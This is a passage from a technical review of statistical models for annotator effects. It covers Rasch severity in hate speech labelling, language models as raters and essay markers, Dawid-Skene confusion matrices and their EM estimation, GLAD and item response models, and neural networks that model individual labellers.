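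Kennedy and colleagues removed workers whose infit was above 1.9 or below 0.37. They also removed workers who said fewer than 20% of the comments they labelled concerned an identity group, since at least six of every 26 comments did. These two rules excluded 24% of the workers. Further checks, on matters such as location, completion time and extreme severity, raised the share excluded to 31.6% and left 7,619 workers.

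Failing the identity rule is good evidence of carelessness, but high infit is weaker evidence because it can reflect either variation in a labeller's ratings from one occasion to another or stable differences between labellers on particular items. A worker who always rates mockery of religion as hateful, and is lenient about everything else, could have the same infit as one who clicks at random. Removing workers for extreme severity is also hard to reconcile with the argument that severity is a legitimate difference that the model adjusts for.

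### Disordered thresholds

A second check is whether the thresholds rise from each answer category to the next, as they do from −1 to +1 in the worked example. There, "neither" is the most likely answer for comments in the middle of the scale, with a probability of up to 58%. If the thresholds were +1 and −1 instead, that probability would never exceed 16%, and labellers would tend to go straight from "disagree" to "agree" as comments became more hateful.

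The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring options. In the version of the human scale that later researchers used, five of the ten questions, including those on violence and genocide, have only two options left. Disorder may occur even when labellers understand the options. Most comments either call for violence or don't, so a middle option may be rare because few comments fit it.

### Severity that changes with the group

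Giving each labeller a single severity assumes that the labeller is equally strict about all comments. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by estimating each worker's severity twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. They kept the difficulties of the questions fixed so that the two estimates were comparable. For 4,276 workers who had rated both kinds of comment, they subtracted one severity from the other.

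Among Black workers, the median difference was 0.35 logits, so for comments of equal estimated hatefulness, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black. Among white workers, the odds were 0.97 times as high, which is almost no difference. The difference varied widely within both groups. It also varied by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not clearly by income or education.

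Sachdeva and colleagues also added a term to the model for each combination of the worker's race and the target's race. Workers in most groups were more inclined to see hate in comments about their own group, and the effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern workers. The significance of these group terms is probably overstated, because that model has no slopes for individual workers. Comparing individual workers is the sounder test, because it counts each person once.

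### Changing the data or changing the model

When ratings do not fit a model, statisticians normally change the model, but researchers in the Rasch tradition keep it and look for the fault in the labellers, the questions or the definition of what is being measured.

The difference matters most when labellers vary in how sharply they distinguish mild comments from hateful ones. Suppose Ana's log-odds of marking a comment as hateful are 2*θ* and Ben's are 0.5*θ*, where *θ* is the comment's score. Ana marks a comment with a score of 1 88% of the time and Ben 62%. At a score of −1, Ana marks it 12% of the time and Ben 38%. Ben is less likely than Ana to mark hateful comments but more likely to mark mild ones, so no single number can describe his severity relative to hers. A statistician would give each of them a slope, while a Rasch analyst would treat Ben's ratings as a sign that he needs better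 instructions, or leave them out.

The argument for the Rasch approach is that a measurement should not depend on who makes it. If the data fit the model, comparisons between comments come out the same whichever labellers rated them, apart from chance, and a team can add new labellers or questions later without changing what the scores mean. Kennedy and colleagues avoided models with varying slopes for this reason. Such models can also hide a badly worded question that the team could have fixed, because they fit a low slope to a question whose answers hardly depend on the comment.

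People differ in how sharply they discriminate between comments, and the Rasch model wastes information by ignoring this. It gives Ben's ratings the same weight as Ana's, although hers give more information about the comment. The bigger objection is that removing people to improve the fit changes whose judgement the scale represents. The ten questions in the hate speech corpus all fit well, with infit between 0.85 and 1.10, but Kennedy and colleagues had already merged response options and excluded nearly a third of the workers.

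The Rasch approach therefore makes most sense during a pilot, when the team can still rewrite questions and retrain labellers. Once labelling is finished, the flexible model is usually better, because the Rasch approach would mean discarding labellers for having unusual views.

### Language models on the hate speech scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the ten questions to language models. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rated 70 heavily labelled reference comments and a larger set of 5,990. A wider group of 33 models rated only the 70. To compare the models with people, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated the models' severities on that scale.

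All nine models had a lower threshold for hatefulness than the median human labeller. GPT-5.4 was the closest to that median, at −0.18. Seven others were between −0.26 and −0.76, and Llama 3.3 70B was below −1. Half of the human labellers are also below the median, so this doesn't make the models outliers.

Across the 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, so more capable models tended to be more severe. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in training, the spread of reasoning models or finer judgement might explain this. Capability leaves about 73% of the variation in severity unexplained. The usual 95% interval for the correlation, about 0.22 to 0.73, is too narrow because four companies made most of the models, and models from the same company are not independent observations.

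A single severity value also hides opposite tendencies on different questions. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the overall hate speech question than their general severity predicted, but most were less likely to do so on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models saw a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models (one of the nine) saw a call for genocide. The models seem to take the extreme questions more literally than people do.

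Question order also affected severity. When the genocide question came first and the sentiment question last, the four least capable of the nine models on the index became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to a more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the nine models' ratings alone. It ranked the 5,990 comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.92). But on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds for the original five options were in no consistent order. Krippendorff's alpha did not reveal this for the violence question, where it was 0.76 among the models and 0.70 among people. The alphas come from the 70 reference comments and the thresholds from the larger set. The two results are compatible because alpha is high when labellers agree on which comments belong at each end of the scale,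 even if they hardly use the middle options.

The models' severity also changed with the group a comment was about. All nine had a lower threshold for hostility in comments about Muslims than in other comments with the same human score, and most had a higher threshold in comments about gay people. These results show where the models differ from the human labellers, but not which of them is right. If the crowd workers underrated hostility towards Muslims, a model that rated it correctly would look biased.

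### Language models as essay markers

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Each model marked every essay three times, giving five sub-scores that add up to a total from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays from an American collection in which two trained people had scored each essay. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the scores, though the protocol went online only afterwards. A severe marker here is one that gives low scores.

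The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. A correlation would not show this 219-point gap because it ignores the general level of the scores. All twelve models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Model severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Brazilian scores, more than any other source except the essays.

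The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from online marking services that published one score per essay. This makes the zero point uncertain but does not affect the spread between models. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the two trained people differed by 1% or less. Two people are too few to show how much human markers vary in general, and these two were trained to a common standard, whereas the models had only a written guide.

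The models' relative severity varied between tasks. Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe of the eleven models on the Brazilian essays but only the sixth most severe on the English ones. Rewording the English marking guide changed the order of the models considerably, whereas rewording the Portuguese guide left it nearly the same. A severity correction estimated on one task may therefore fail on another.

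Even on the same task, a correction removes only part of the error. Subtracting each model's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite would have wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction, judged against the human scores. After the correction, it would have wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which a single severity term cannot remove.

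### Halo

Halo occurs when one overall impression influences every sub-score, so that a marker who likes an essay's argument also gives it high marks for grammar. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so correlated sub-scores are not enough to show halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a Rasch model to remove the effects of essay quality, marker severity and the difficulty of each sub-score, then measured how strongly the residuals correlated.

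The planned comparison suggested that models had more halo than people, with an average correlation of 0.26 against 0.15. But the models' figure came from the Brazilian essays and the people's from the English ones. When Sunkavalli had models give the same sub-scores as the trained people on the same two sets of English essays, the result reversed:

| English essays | Models (median) | Two trained people |
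|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The halo measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis, so the reversal doesn't show that people have more halo. When Sunkavalli analysed the people without the models, the people's figures were only 0.00 to 0.26. This is probably because there are many models in the joint analysis, and they largely determine each essay's estimated quality. A person who likes an essay more than the models do then has leftovers above zero on every sub-score, which looks like halo even if it is a considered difference of opinion. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request reduced the median halo among six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16.

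The same correlation between sub-scores violates an assumption of the Rasch model, which treats them as independent given the terms in the model. The markers' infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, below the expected value of 1. A strict Rasch analyst would have revised the marking scheme. Sunkavalli kept the model as a description and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages. This check works because the design was crossed.

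### Changes between model versions

A company that replaces a language model with a newer version in effect hires a different marker. All five replacements that Sunkavalli tested changed the average score on the Brazilian essays by more than chance could explain:

| Change | Shift in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
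| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally able year groups, the second group would have appeared 133 points worse. The two Sonnet updates show that the direction of the shift was not predictable even within one family of models. Keeping the old version is not always possible, as Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

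Agreement with the human scores also changed clearly in four of the five cases, whereas Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity but not agreement, making the changes hard to notice. However, a change in agreement doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient. Having both versions mark the same essays is a more direct check. With 20 essays, it would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions would take about 100 essays.

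## Confusion matrices when the true label is unknown

A severity estimate describes a labeller with one number. But someone who sorts patients into four health categories can make twelve kinds of mistake, some often and others never. A confusion matrix, with one row for each true category and one column for each label, shows each kind of mistake separately. If the only labels are yes and no, two numbers are enough. Sensitivity is the share of true yes items that the labeller marks yes, and specificity is the share of true no items that the labeller marks no.

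Anyone who knows the true labels can fill in the confusion matrix by counting, but most teams collect labels because they don't know the true ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the matrices using only the pattern of agreement between labellers.

### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of the five rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings.

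Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) refitted the model to these data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They estimated that 38% of patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. The anaesthetist with three sets of ratings rated category 1 patients correctly 86% of the time and put them in category 2 in 10% of cases. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model left almost no doubt about the category. One of the exceptions had four ratings of 2 and three of 1, and the model gave category 2 a probability of 60%.

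### The alternating estimation

The difficulty is circular. Good estimates of the true labels require the confusion matrices, and good estimates of the matrices require the true labels. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess and improves each in turn:

1. Guess the true labels, usually from the votes. If two of three labellers said yes, the item starts with a 67% probability of being a yes.
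2. Estimate each labeller's confusion matrix from these guesses. The item above counts as two thirds of a yes item and one third of a no item. A labeller's sensitivity is the sum of the yes probabilities of the items they marked yes, divided by the sum for all the items they labelled. The average probability over all items gives the overall share of yes items.
3. Use the matrices to update the probability for each item.
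4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation (EM). Its results differ from a majority vote because labellers who usually agree with the others get lower estimated error rates in step 2, so their labels get more weight in step 3.

### One update by hand

Suppose that 30% of items are yes items and three labellers have judged one item:

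| Labeller | Sensitivity | Specificity | Label given | Probability of that label if the truth is yes | Probability of that label if the truth is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | No | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For each possible truth, the method multiplies the share of such items by the probabilities of the three labels:

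yes: 0.3 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.0540

no: 0.7 × 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.0665

probability of yes = 0.0540 / (0.0540 + 0.0665) = 0.45

The model gives yes a probability of 45%, although two of the three labellers said yes, because the share of yes items is low. If half of all items were yes items, the same three labels would give 65%. In the next round, this item adds 0.45 to A's count of correct yes labels and 0.55 to A's count of false alarms.

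### Useless labels and biased labels

C's label has no influence because C is equally likely to give it whether the truth is yes or no, so it multiplies both products by 0.50 and cancels out. The same is true of any labeller whose labels do not depend on the item. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the example of a labeller who chooses the first of two categories 90% of the time whatever the truth is. A majority vote would give that person's labels the same weight as everyone else's.

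Spammers can look fairly accurate. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, uses labels from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players say how phrases in a text refer to things. Seven players who had admitted to spamming had a median accuracy of 55%, because a player who always chooses the most common label is often right. One spammer's confusion matrix shows this habit, with a probability of at least 92% for the same label in every row.

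A labeller with a strong bias can still be very informative. Suppose D marks 95% of true yes items as yes, but also marks 60% of true no items as yes. If 30% of the items are truly yes, D is right only 56.5% of the time, whereas someone who always said no would be right 70% of the time. But D says no to only 5% of yes items and to 40% of no items, so a no from D is strong evidence that the true label is no. If D also judged the item in the table and said no, the probability of yes would fall from 45% to 9%. A yes from D would raise it only to 56%.

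Pullin and colleagues studied five dentists who looked for tooth decay on X-rays. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones. The fifth was much better at recognising decay than healthy teeth, and on 789 X-rays was the only one to report decay. The model gives little weight to decay that only this dentist reports, but a lot to this dentist's opinion that a tooth is healthy.

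### Labellers with few labels

A labeller who has seen only two true yes items and marked both correctly gets an estimated sensitivity of 100%. The method then assigns zero probability to that person answering no on a yes item, so a single no from them makes the whole product for yes zero, however many other labellers answered yes.

A prior keeps a small number of labels from producing an extreme estimate. Pullin and colleagues' software starts each row of the matrix with the equivalent of about eight earlier labels, 60% of them correct. If someone labels two positive items, both correctly, their estimated sensitivity is then about (4.8 + 2) / (8 + 2) = 68%, rather than 100%.

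The hierarchical version estimates the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. With two labels, it assumes that labellers' sensitivities come from a common distribution:

logit(sensitivity of labeller *i*) ~ Normal(pool average, pool variance)

It treats specificity in the same way. This is the partial pooling described earlier, applied to confusion matrices instead of severity.

### GLAD and item difficulty

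Dawid and Skene's model has no term for how hard an item is. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added one in 2009 in a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). Its formula for two labels is:

logit(probability that labeller *i* is right about item *j*) = ability(*i*) × clarity(*j*)

Clarity is the inverse of difficulty and is always positive. A labeller with an ability of 1 is right 95% of the time on an item with a clarity of 3, but 55% of the time on one with a clarity of 0.2. A labeller with an ability of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative ability is wrong more often than right. The estimation alternates as before, except that step 2 now adjusts the abilities and clarities.

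In GLAD, a labeller has the same ability on yes items as on no items, so the model, unlike a confusion matrix, cannot distinguish someone who says yes too often from someone who says no too often. It also cannot represent a trick question, because anyone with a positive ability has at least a 50% chance of labelling an item correctly, however unclear the item is.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD in a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper describes 25 good labellers for every bad one, but with so many good labellers a majority vote would almost never be wrong, so the ratio was probably reversed. If so, almost all the labellers were close to guessing on the hard images, which seems to have suited GLAD.

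Whitehill and colleagues (2009) asked 20 crowd workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. Their model, GLAD, estimates each labeller's skill and each photograph's difficulty. It matched two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs and majority vote on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. The test did not include Dawid and Skene's model, which estimates labellers' errors but not photograph difficulty, so the gain could come from modelling the labellers, the photographs or both.

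### Comparisons on real data

In 2018, Paun and colleagues compared six models with majority vote on four datasets that had expert labels. The table shows the share of items on which each method agreed with the experts:

| Method | Does one sentence follow from another? (164 labellers) | Phrase Detectives (294 labellers) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One confusion matrix shared by all labellers | 0.89 | 0.87 |
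| Item difficulty only | 0.89 | – |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Hierarchical Dawid and Skene | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Labellers and item difficulty | 0.93 | – |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 |

MACE assumes that each label is either the true answer or a guess that follows the labeller's own habits. Every method reached the same accuracy on the other two datasets, 0.99 for word meanings and 0.94 for the order of events. Where the methods differed, modelling the labellers helped, but modelling only the items did not.

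The hierarchical version did poorly on Phrase Detectives, where a handful of skilled players had given most of the labels and many weaker players had given the rest. Paun and colleagues suggest that one common distribution doesn't fit both groups. But the hierarchical version was much better at predicting labels held back from the word-meaning data, where the median labeller had judged only 20 items. There, the original model predicted worse than a model with a single matrix for everyone, a sign that it had fitted chance patterns in individual labellers' answers.

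Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, published a newer comparison. Item response models are the family of test models to which the Rasch model belongs. The simplest version here uses ability minus difficulty where GLAD multiplies:

logit(probability that labeller *i* is right about item *j*) = ability(*i*) − difficulty(*j*)

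With subtraction, a hard enough item can bring the chance of a right answer below 50%, so the model can represent trick questions. Other versions let items differ in how sharply they separate strong labellers from weak ones, or add a chance of guessing correctly. Each of the three versions also has a form that gives every labeller a separate ability for each category. The table shows F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of a category's items that a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

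| Dataset | Labellers | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | GLAD | MACE | Best of six item response models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking animals | 20 | 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Music genres | 44 | 4 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Film reviews | 203 | 6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.918 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 164 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.922 | 0.931 |
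| CIFAR-10H images | 2,571 | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10N images | 747 | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.915 |

An item response model had the highest score on four of the six datasets, but it beat the best older method by less than 0.004. The last column also overstates these models' performance, because it shows the best of six versions, chosen after the results were in, and no single version was best on every dataset. The comparison did not include the hierarchical version of Dawid and Skene's model.

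The gain over majority vote varied much more: it was about 0.10 for music genres and zero for CIFAR-10H, where 51 labels per image leave few errors to correct. Dawid and Skene's model did well on the animals, where particular species are easy to confuse and each person gave about 2,600 labels. It did slightly worse than majority vote on CIFAR-10N, probably because a matrix for ten categories has 90 free probabilities and the average person gave only about 200 labels.

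### The same error rates on every item

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a labeller has the same chance of mislabelling every item whose true label is yes. Suppose five labellers are each right 80% of the time. If all items are equally hard, the majority is wrong on 6% of them. If instead half the items are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and each labeller is right 60% of the time on the rest, everyone's average is still 80%, but the majority is wrong on 16% of items.

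The model's probabilities also become too extreme. If yes and no items are equally common, a model that assumes every labeller is 80% accurate gives a four-to-one majority a 98% chance of being right. But only the hard items produce split votes, and on those items a four-to-one majority has a 77% chance of being right.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, checked this assumption on the dental X-rays and the sentence pairs from the comparisons above. They generated artificial labels from each fitted model and compared their vote counts with the real ones. Dawid and Skene's model failed. The only models that passed had a difficulty term for items and separate sensitivities and specificities for labellers.

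A difficulty term makes an item harder for every labeller, so it does not account for labellers' different specialities. Someone who judges political jokes well and religious jokes badly still gets one confusion matrix, averaged over both kinds. The model then gives their labels too little weight on political jokes and too much on religious ones.

### Independent errors

The method multiplies the labellers' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If three labellers with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 all say yes, and yes and no items are equally common, the method gives a 98% probability that the true label is yes. If two of them copied the third, the probability should be 80%. The three ratings from one anaesthetist in Dawid and Skene's example raise the same problem, because a doctor who misread something on a form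 the first time could easily misread it again.

Because some items are harder than others, labellers also tend to make errors on the same items. In *randomLCA*, Beath recommends a random effect for each item to account for this. The random effect makes the model less confident about hard items, but does not help if most labellers make the same mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter report that labellers who marked names in a text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, which raised their agreement.

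This example shows what the method does with a shared mistake. Five people label 100 comments. All five mark the same 30 comments as harmful and the same 50 as harmless. The other 20 are sarcastic and harmful, but three of the five miss the sarcasm and mark these comments as harmless.

| Round | Probability that a sarcastic comment is harmful |
|---|---|
| Starting votes | 40% |
| After one update | 13% |
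| After two updates | 0.4% |

The probability continues to fall towards zero. The three people who missed the sarcasm end with perfect confusion matrices. The two who were right about every comment end with a specificity of 71%, because the model counts their 20 correct labels as false alarms. A majority vote would have produced the same wrong labels, but without the near-certainty or the lower scores for the two best labellers. A team that used the matrices to decide whom to keep would dismiss those two.

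The wrong answer, "harmless", also fits the model better than the right one. The model treats each person's mistakes as independent, and there are 60 mistakes if the comments are harmful (three people made 20 each) but only 40 if they are harmless. The model can choose the minority's label only when the majority's members have poor records on other items, and here they don't.

Known answers help if they cover enough of the items that labellers got wrong. Whitehill and colleagues point out that an analyst can fix the labels of items whose true label is certain and let the method estimate the rest. Fixing the 30 obviously harmful comments would change nothing, because nobody got those wrong. Fixing five of the sarcastic ones would still leave the other 15 with a probability of about 4%. If ten are fixed, the method gets the other ten right.

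### One true label

The votes in this example would be the same if the 20 comments mocked a religion and the two people in the minority simply had a broader view of harm. The earlier example of the labeller who marked religious mockery raised the question of whether such comments have a single true label. The method assumes that they do. It would label the comments harmless with near-certainty and record the broader view as a specificity of 71%. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates can be biased against people who hold valid minority views.

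The model's label probabilities do not measure how much people agree. A comment that divides the labellers three to two can still end with a probability of almost 0 or 1, because the model estimates which label is true on the assumption that exactly one is. A team that wants to know how many people find a comment harmful needs the votes themselves or a multilevel model of them.

### Better than chance

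The labels alone don't show which true category is yes and which is no. In the worked update, suppose the analyst swapped the two true categories but left the labels unchanged. The share of yes items would become 70%, and A's sensitivity would change from 0.9 to 0.2 and specificity from 0.8 to 0.1. Every set of labels would be exactly as probable as before, so the model has two solutions, one in which most labellers are usually right and one in which they are usually wrong.

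Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the solution in which most labellers are right. A few labellers who reverse the scale by mistake then do no harm, because the model learns to invert their answers. When Whitehill and colleagues added artificial labels that tended to be the opposite of the truth, GLAD detected the reversal, while majority vote became much less accurate. But if most labellers reverse the scale, the method treats the reversed labels as true and the careful minority as always wrong.

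Han and colleagues rule out the mirror image by requiring each labeller's sensitivity and specificity to sum to more than 1. This assumes that nobody answers backwards, so a person who did would look like someone whose labels contain almost no information. Paun and colleagues instead compare the results with a small sample of expert labels, about five items per category, and swap the categories if that improves the match. A sample this small is enough to detect a reversed scale, but it could easily contain none of the items on which most labellers make the same mistake.

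## What a trained model learns from who labelled the data

Developers often train a model directly on the labels, without estimating any labeller's severity or confusion matrix. How labeller effects then influence the model depends on whether they cancel out over many labels.

Suppose people would call a certain kind of comment harmful 40% of the time, and a classifier flags anything with an estimated probability above 50%. If labellers choose a fifth of their labels by flipping a coin, the rate in the data becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%. Coin flips move every rate towards 50% but never past it, so with enough data the classifier still does not flag these comments. However, the gap to 50% has shrunk from ten points to eight, so the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels to be equally sure which side of 50% the rate is on.

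A stable shift in a person's labels carries over to a classifier trained on them, and more labels from the same person only make the classifier more certain. The severe person in the opening example, who marked more comments as harmful, differed from the lenient one by 0.98 logits. That difference raises a 40% chance of a comment being marked harmful to 64%, so a classifier trained on the severe person's labels flags the comment. Carelessness can also cause a shift, for instance if bored labellers always answer "no".

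When comments are randomly assigned to a mixed pool of labellers, the text of a comment gives no clue to who labelled it, so the classifier can only learn the pool's average. It can learn different standards for different labellers if the text does give a clue, as happens when particular people receive particular kinds of item (covered in a later section) or when labellers write the items themselves.

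### People who write the examples

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three tests of language understanding for which crowd workers had written the questions or sentences. They trained BERT, a small language model of the time, with and without an identifier for the writer attached to each example:

| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
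|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also recognise prolific writers from their text alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, though scores were below 0.5 for MNLI.

The researchers then tested BERT on questions by writers left out of its training data. They held out five groups of five less productive OpenBookQA writers, and accuracy on each group's questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random set of the same size. The 23-point drop comes from only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but accuracy was much lower for all five groups. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

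Some writers may simply write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's held-out questions into the training data, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not happen if the questions were just hard. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, which is far larger and less dominated by a few writers.

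These findings concern people who write questions, although they are often cited as evidence about labellers. Question writers have habits of phrasing that a model can use as a shortcut to the answer, whereas someone who only marks a comment as harmful adds nothing to its text. The 23-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on labels from new people.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also shows that written explanations can help identify who labelled an example. The study used 500 sentence pairs that four people had labelled and explained in writing. From a single label and its explanation, a classifier picked the right person about 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. From the average of 50 examples by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Simple features such as length, negation and quotation gave 50% accuracy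 on a single example, so much of the signal probably comes from how people write.

### Splitting the data by labeller

Geva and colleagues recommend that nobody contribute to both the training data and the test data. The same split works for people who only label. The developer sets aside some labellers, removes all their labels from the training data and tests the model on those labels. A stricter version also removes the items they labelled from the training data, since the model would otherwise train on the same texts with other people's labels.

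Training and test data are usually split by item, so the same people label both sets. If one person supplied most of the labels, a classifier that has learned that person's severity will score well on the test because of it. Splitting by labeller exposes this, and repeating the split with different people held out shows how much the score depends on who they are. Splitting by labeller can't expose a bias shared by the whole pool, because the held-out people have it too. It may make little difference for a model trained on thousands of labellers without identifiers, since two random halves of a large pool have nearly the same average severity. It matters most for models that include a term for each labeller.

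### Neural networks with labeller terms

The multilevel models described earlier add a labeller's shift to an item's score. Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, built the same idea into a neural network. The network reads the text and produces a score for each possible label, *h*(text). A random intercept adds the labeller's own shifts before the scores become probabilities:

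P(label | text, labeller *i*) = softmax( *h*(text) + *ρ*ᵢ ), with *ρ*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, Σ)

Softmax extends the logit conversion to several categories. As in any multilevel model, labellers who supplied few labels get shifts close to zero. A second version uses random slopes, which give each labeller a separate final layer drawn from a distribution around a shared layer.

Multi-task learning also gives each labeller a separate output on top of shared layers, but usually without training the outputs to resemble each other, so each output is trained on only one person's labels. Other models represent each labeller by an embedding, a list of numbers that the network adjusts during training and combines with the text. The simplest variant adds an identifier such as "annotator 72" to the text.

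These designs differ in what they offer for somebody new:

| Labeller information in the model | Prediction for a new labeller |
|---|---|
| Random intercept or slope | That of a typical labeller |
| One output per labeller | None, unless the developer averages the existing outputs |
| Embedding or identifier | No useful adjustment, because training never set one for this person |
| Demographics | That of known labellers with similar characteristics |
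| Earlier labels placed in a prompt | A personal one, once the person has labelled a few items |

More elaborate designs are not generally better. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) compared several designs on seven datasets. On all seven, a simple identifier token predicted individual labels better than one output per labeller. On a hate speech dataset with 18 labellers, the F1 score was 76.5 with the token and 70.5 with one output per labeller. In about 3,000 artificial subsets, the number of labels per person mattered more than the number of people or items.

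### Known labellers and new ones

Gantt and colleagues tested their models on known and new labellers. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means no better than a constant guess and 1 is the best that any model without labeller information could do. Deng, Zhang and colleagues also tested on known and new labellers in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), using embeddings for the labellers and for the labels they had given elsewhere.

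| Task and measure | Known labellers: text only | Known labellers: with labeller terms | New labellers: text only | New labellers: with labeller terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantt, three categories (rescaled accuracy) | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Gantt, ratings from 0 to 1 (rescaled correlation) | 0.35 | 1.53 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Deng, emotion (accuracy) | 63.0% | 69.9% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Deng, sentiment (accuracy) | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 37.9% |

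The rows for Gantt and colleagues show the random intercept model. Random slopes did no better for known labellers and much worse for new ones, where the accuracy score was 0.42. Gantt and colleagues describe a steep fall in performance on new labellers. On the three-category task, however, the intercept model only lost its advantage over the text-only model and still scored at least as well. On the continuous ratings and on sentiment, the labeller terms made performance worse.

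Results with larger language models are similar. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who had judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. For labellers seen in training, adding age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions a little, and adding an identifier improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the identifier alone. For new labellers, adding any of this information to the text did not noticeably improve predictions. The gains from demographics came mainly from labellers whose combination of characteristics was unique and so worked as an identifier.

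Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach a more favourable conclusion about demographics. Their model, using six or more characteristics together, reached an F1 score of 0.725 on the Measuring Hate Speech data, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate output for each labeller. They attribute earlier negative results to such separate outputs, which work badly when each labeller gives few labels. Labellers in their hate speech training data gave about ten each on average. That doesn't explain the Llama 3 results, because those experiments used no separate outputs. Zhang and Çöltekin also split their data by text, so nearly all the hate speech labellers in the test set had appeared in training. A long enough list of characteristics can identify one person, so their model may partly be recognising individuals.

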